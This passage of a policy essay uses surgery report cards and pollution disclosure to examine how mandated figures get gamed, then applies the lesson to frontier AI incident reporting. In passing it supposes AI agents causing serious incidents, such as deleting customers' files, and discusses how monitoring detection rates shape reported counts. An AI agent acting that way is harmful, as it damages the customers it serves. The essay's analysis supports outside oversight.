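Surgeons could also improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients. Take a surgeon with 90 ordinary patients, who each have a 1% chance of dying in surgery, and 10 very sick ones, who each have a 20% chance. On average, 2.9 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon refuses the sick patients, the published death rate drops from 2.9% to 1%. But if those ten each have a 40% chance of dying without surgery, the expected number of deaths among the original 100 rises to 4.9. Risk adjustment reduces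 the temptation but doesn't remove it, because a surgeon can see signs of danger that the formula leaves out. In a 1996 survey, 63% of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) measured the overall effect of the report cards by comparing elderly heart-attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. The economists included patients who didn't have surgery, so that surgeons' choices about whom to operate on couldn't affect who was counted. After the report cards appeared, patients and hospitals became better matched, but surgeons also selected healthier patients. Overall, treatment cost more and sicker patients did worse. The economists concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. An earlier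 study by Peterson and colleagues (1998), however, found no sign that elderly New Yorkers had lost access to bypass surgery.

### Pollution that disappeared on paper

The US Toxics Release Inventory has published factories' yearly releases of listed chemicals since the late 1980s. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half in the first decade or so. Some of the response was real and quick. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites research showing that some chemical companies began cutting pollution before the public or the press reacted.

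Other reductions came from changes in accounting. Factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower the reported figure even if actual releases stay the same. Since 1991, factories have also had to report the waste they recycle. A factory that produces 100 tonnes of waste solvent and recycles 60 on site should report 100 tonnes. If it redefines the recycling as part of its production process, it can report 40 without changing its operations. Natan and Miller (1998) investigated the factories behind some of the largest reported changes and found that such redefinitions explained much of the decrease.

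Few people were in a position to object, because when Fung and colleagues wrote, nobody systematically audited the companies' data and no simple measure accounted for how toxic each chemical was. For example, if a factory replaces 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 10 pounds of a chemical that is a thousand times as toxic, its releases fall by 99% by weight, but the danger could be ten times as great.

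### What separated success from failure

Three things seem to matter in these cases: a measure that keeps its meaning, inspection by outsiders, and someone who can use the figure to make a choice.

| Case | Stable measure | Outside inspection | User able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK pay gap | Yes | Filing checked, accuracy not | Job applicants |
| Self-driving disengagements | No | Little | Mainly the regulator |
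| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Mostly | Yes | Diners at the door |
| Heart-surgery death rates | Deaths yes, risk factors no | Some checks of patient records | Referring doctors, rarely patients in an emergency |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Weight yes, estimation methods no | No systematic audit | Managers, investors and residents' groups |

The conditions don't predict the results perfectly. The pay gap rules seem to have changed pay although nobody checked the figures. The surgery report cards may have harmed patients even though they counted deaths, which are a very stable measure.

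The easiest way for each organisation to improve its figure explains more. An employer could narrow its pay gap by holding back men's pay, which is a real change even if many supporters of the policy had hoped for a different one. A restaurant's obvious route to a better hygiene grade is to clean the kitchen. But a surgeon could improve their figure by turning away a dying patient, a factory by redefining its recycling, and a car company by telling its test drivers to wait a little longer. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. These cases suggest that this happens mainly when gaming the measure is easier than making real improvements. Inspection and precise definitions help because they make gaming harder.

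### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI meets the first condition poorly, at least for capability tests, which go out of date much faster than accounting figures. Weil and colleagues warn that disclosure systems deteriorate unless their designers let them change with markets and science. California took a decade to replace a poor measure of self-driving cars. If a rule based on an AI test took as long to correct, it would be wrong for most of the time it was in force.

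The small number of companies makes inspection easier but makes it much harder to find out whether the figures do any good. The British economists could compare thousands of firms on either side of a legal threshold. If a rule covers every frontier developer, there will be no similar companies outside it, and nobody will be able to tell whether the rule caused any fall in incidents.

The most serious difficulty is probably the incentive not to look for problems. A developer's agents might cause 100 serious incidents a year, of which its monitoring catches 30. If the developer improves the monitoring to catch 90%, and uses what it learns to halve the number of incidents, it will report 45 of the remaining 50. Its published count will rise by half even though its agents have become safer. An executive whose bonus or reputation depends on that count would do better not to improve the monitoring.

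Restaurants don't have this problem because the county does the searching, so a restaurant can't raise its score by looking less carefully. Outside evaluators could do something similar for AI by searching each company's records with the same tools for the same number of hours. The number of incidents found would then no longer depend on how hard the company looked. Where a company does its own searching, publishing the detection rate with the count would show the improvement in the example, from 100 incidents (30 divided by 0.3) to 50 (45 divided by 0.9). But an outsider would have to measure that rate, because otherwise the company could manipulate the rate instead of the count.

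A developer could also avoid difficult cases, as the surgeons did. If its agents cause most of their incidents while repairing security flaws, it could stop offering that service and report a lower incident rate, although its customers' systems might become less secure. It could also move its riskiest experiments to an affiliate that the rule doesn't cover. Dranove and colleagues avoided this selection problem by studying a group of patients that surgeons hadn't chosen. The equivalent for AI would be test tasks chosen by an outside evaluator, with refusals reported alongside failures.

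Fung and colleagues think disclosure suits problems for which uneven results are acceptable. This requirement counts against relying on disclosure alone for the worst risks. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of requiring labels and letting drivers decide, because labels would have left some communities breathing more lead than others. If five developers publish their figures and four become more careful, the fifth can still cause a catastrophe for everyone. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) likewise advises policymakers to decide which problems need a meaningful regulatory response and then work out what would help.

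### Regulators, investors and insurers as users

Supporters of compulsory AI figures can reply that the figures are meant for regulators, investors and insurers rather than consumers. Hardly anyone will compare incident rates before using a chatbot, but these institutions have experts who can read a technical table, and they make decisions that developers care about. This answers much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case, which depends heavily on the limits of ordinary people's time and knowledge.

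There is some evidence that they did. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after they had to disclose them in their annual reports. Saeri and colleagues also show how little companies volunteer. They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample omits some leading developers because they weren't listed on a stock exchange. Still, investors who rely on what companies choose to mention will read very little about loss of control.

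A regulator can use a figure only if it has the power to respond. California's new self-driving rules allow the Department of Motor Vehicles to limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive. In November 2026 the department banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard", as Kelety reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, provides for fines but doesn't let the state restrict a model in this way. A regulator must also be willing to use its power, and New York City mostly didn't check employers' bias audits even though it could have.

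Investors respond quickly. When the first Toxics Release Inventory figures came out in 1989, the publicly traded companies named in them lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day, according to a 1995 study by the economist James Hamilton. But investors want profits, so they may welcome a figure that was meant as a warning. If a developer reports that AI now does 60% of its research, a regulator may worry about oversight while shareholders see a company pulling ahead of its rivals, and its share price could rise. A count of security breaches is less likely to have this effect, because breaches cost shareholders money too.

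When a company's policy comes up for renewal, its insurer can charge more, exclude certain uses or refuse cover. It can also insist on inspecting the company first, as American boiler insurers did in the nineteenth century, which would supply the outside check that most of the five cases lacked. Standard figures would help insurers compare developers. But the cap on a policy's payout limits an insurer's interest in safety. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, a disaster that does $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $500 million. The insurer would therefore have good reason to study how often a developer's agents delete customers' files, but much less reason to distinguish a large disaster from a catastrophic one.
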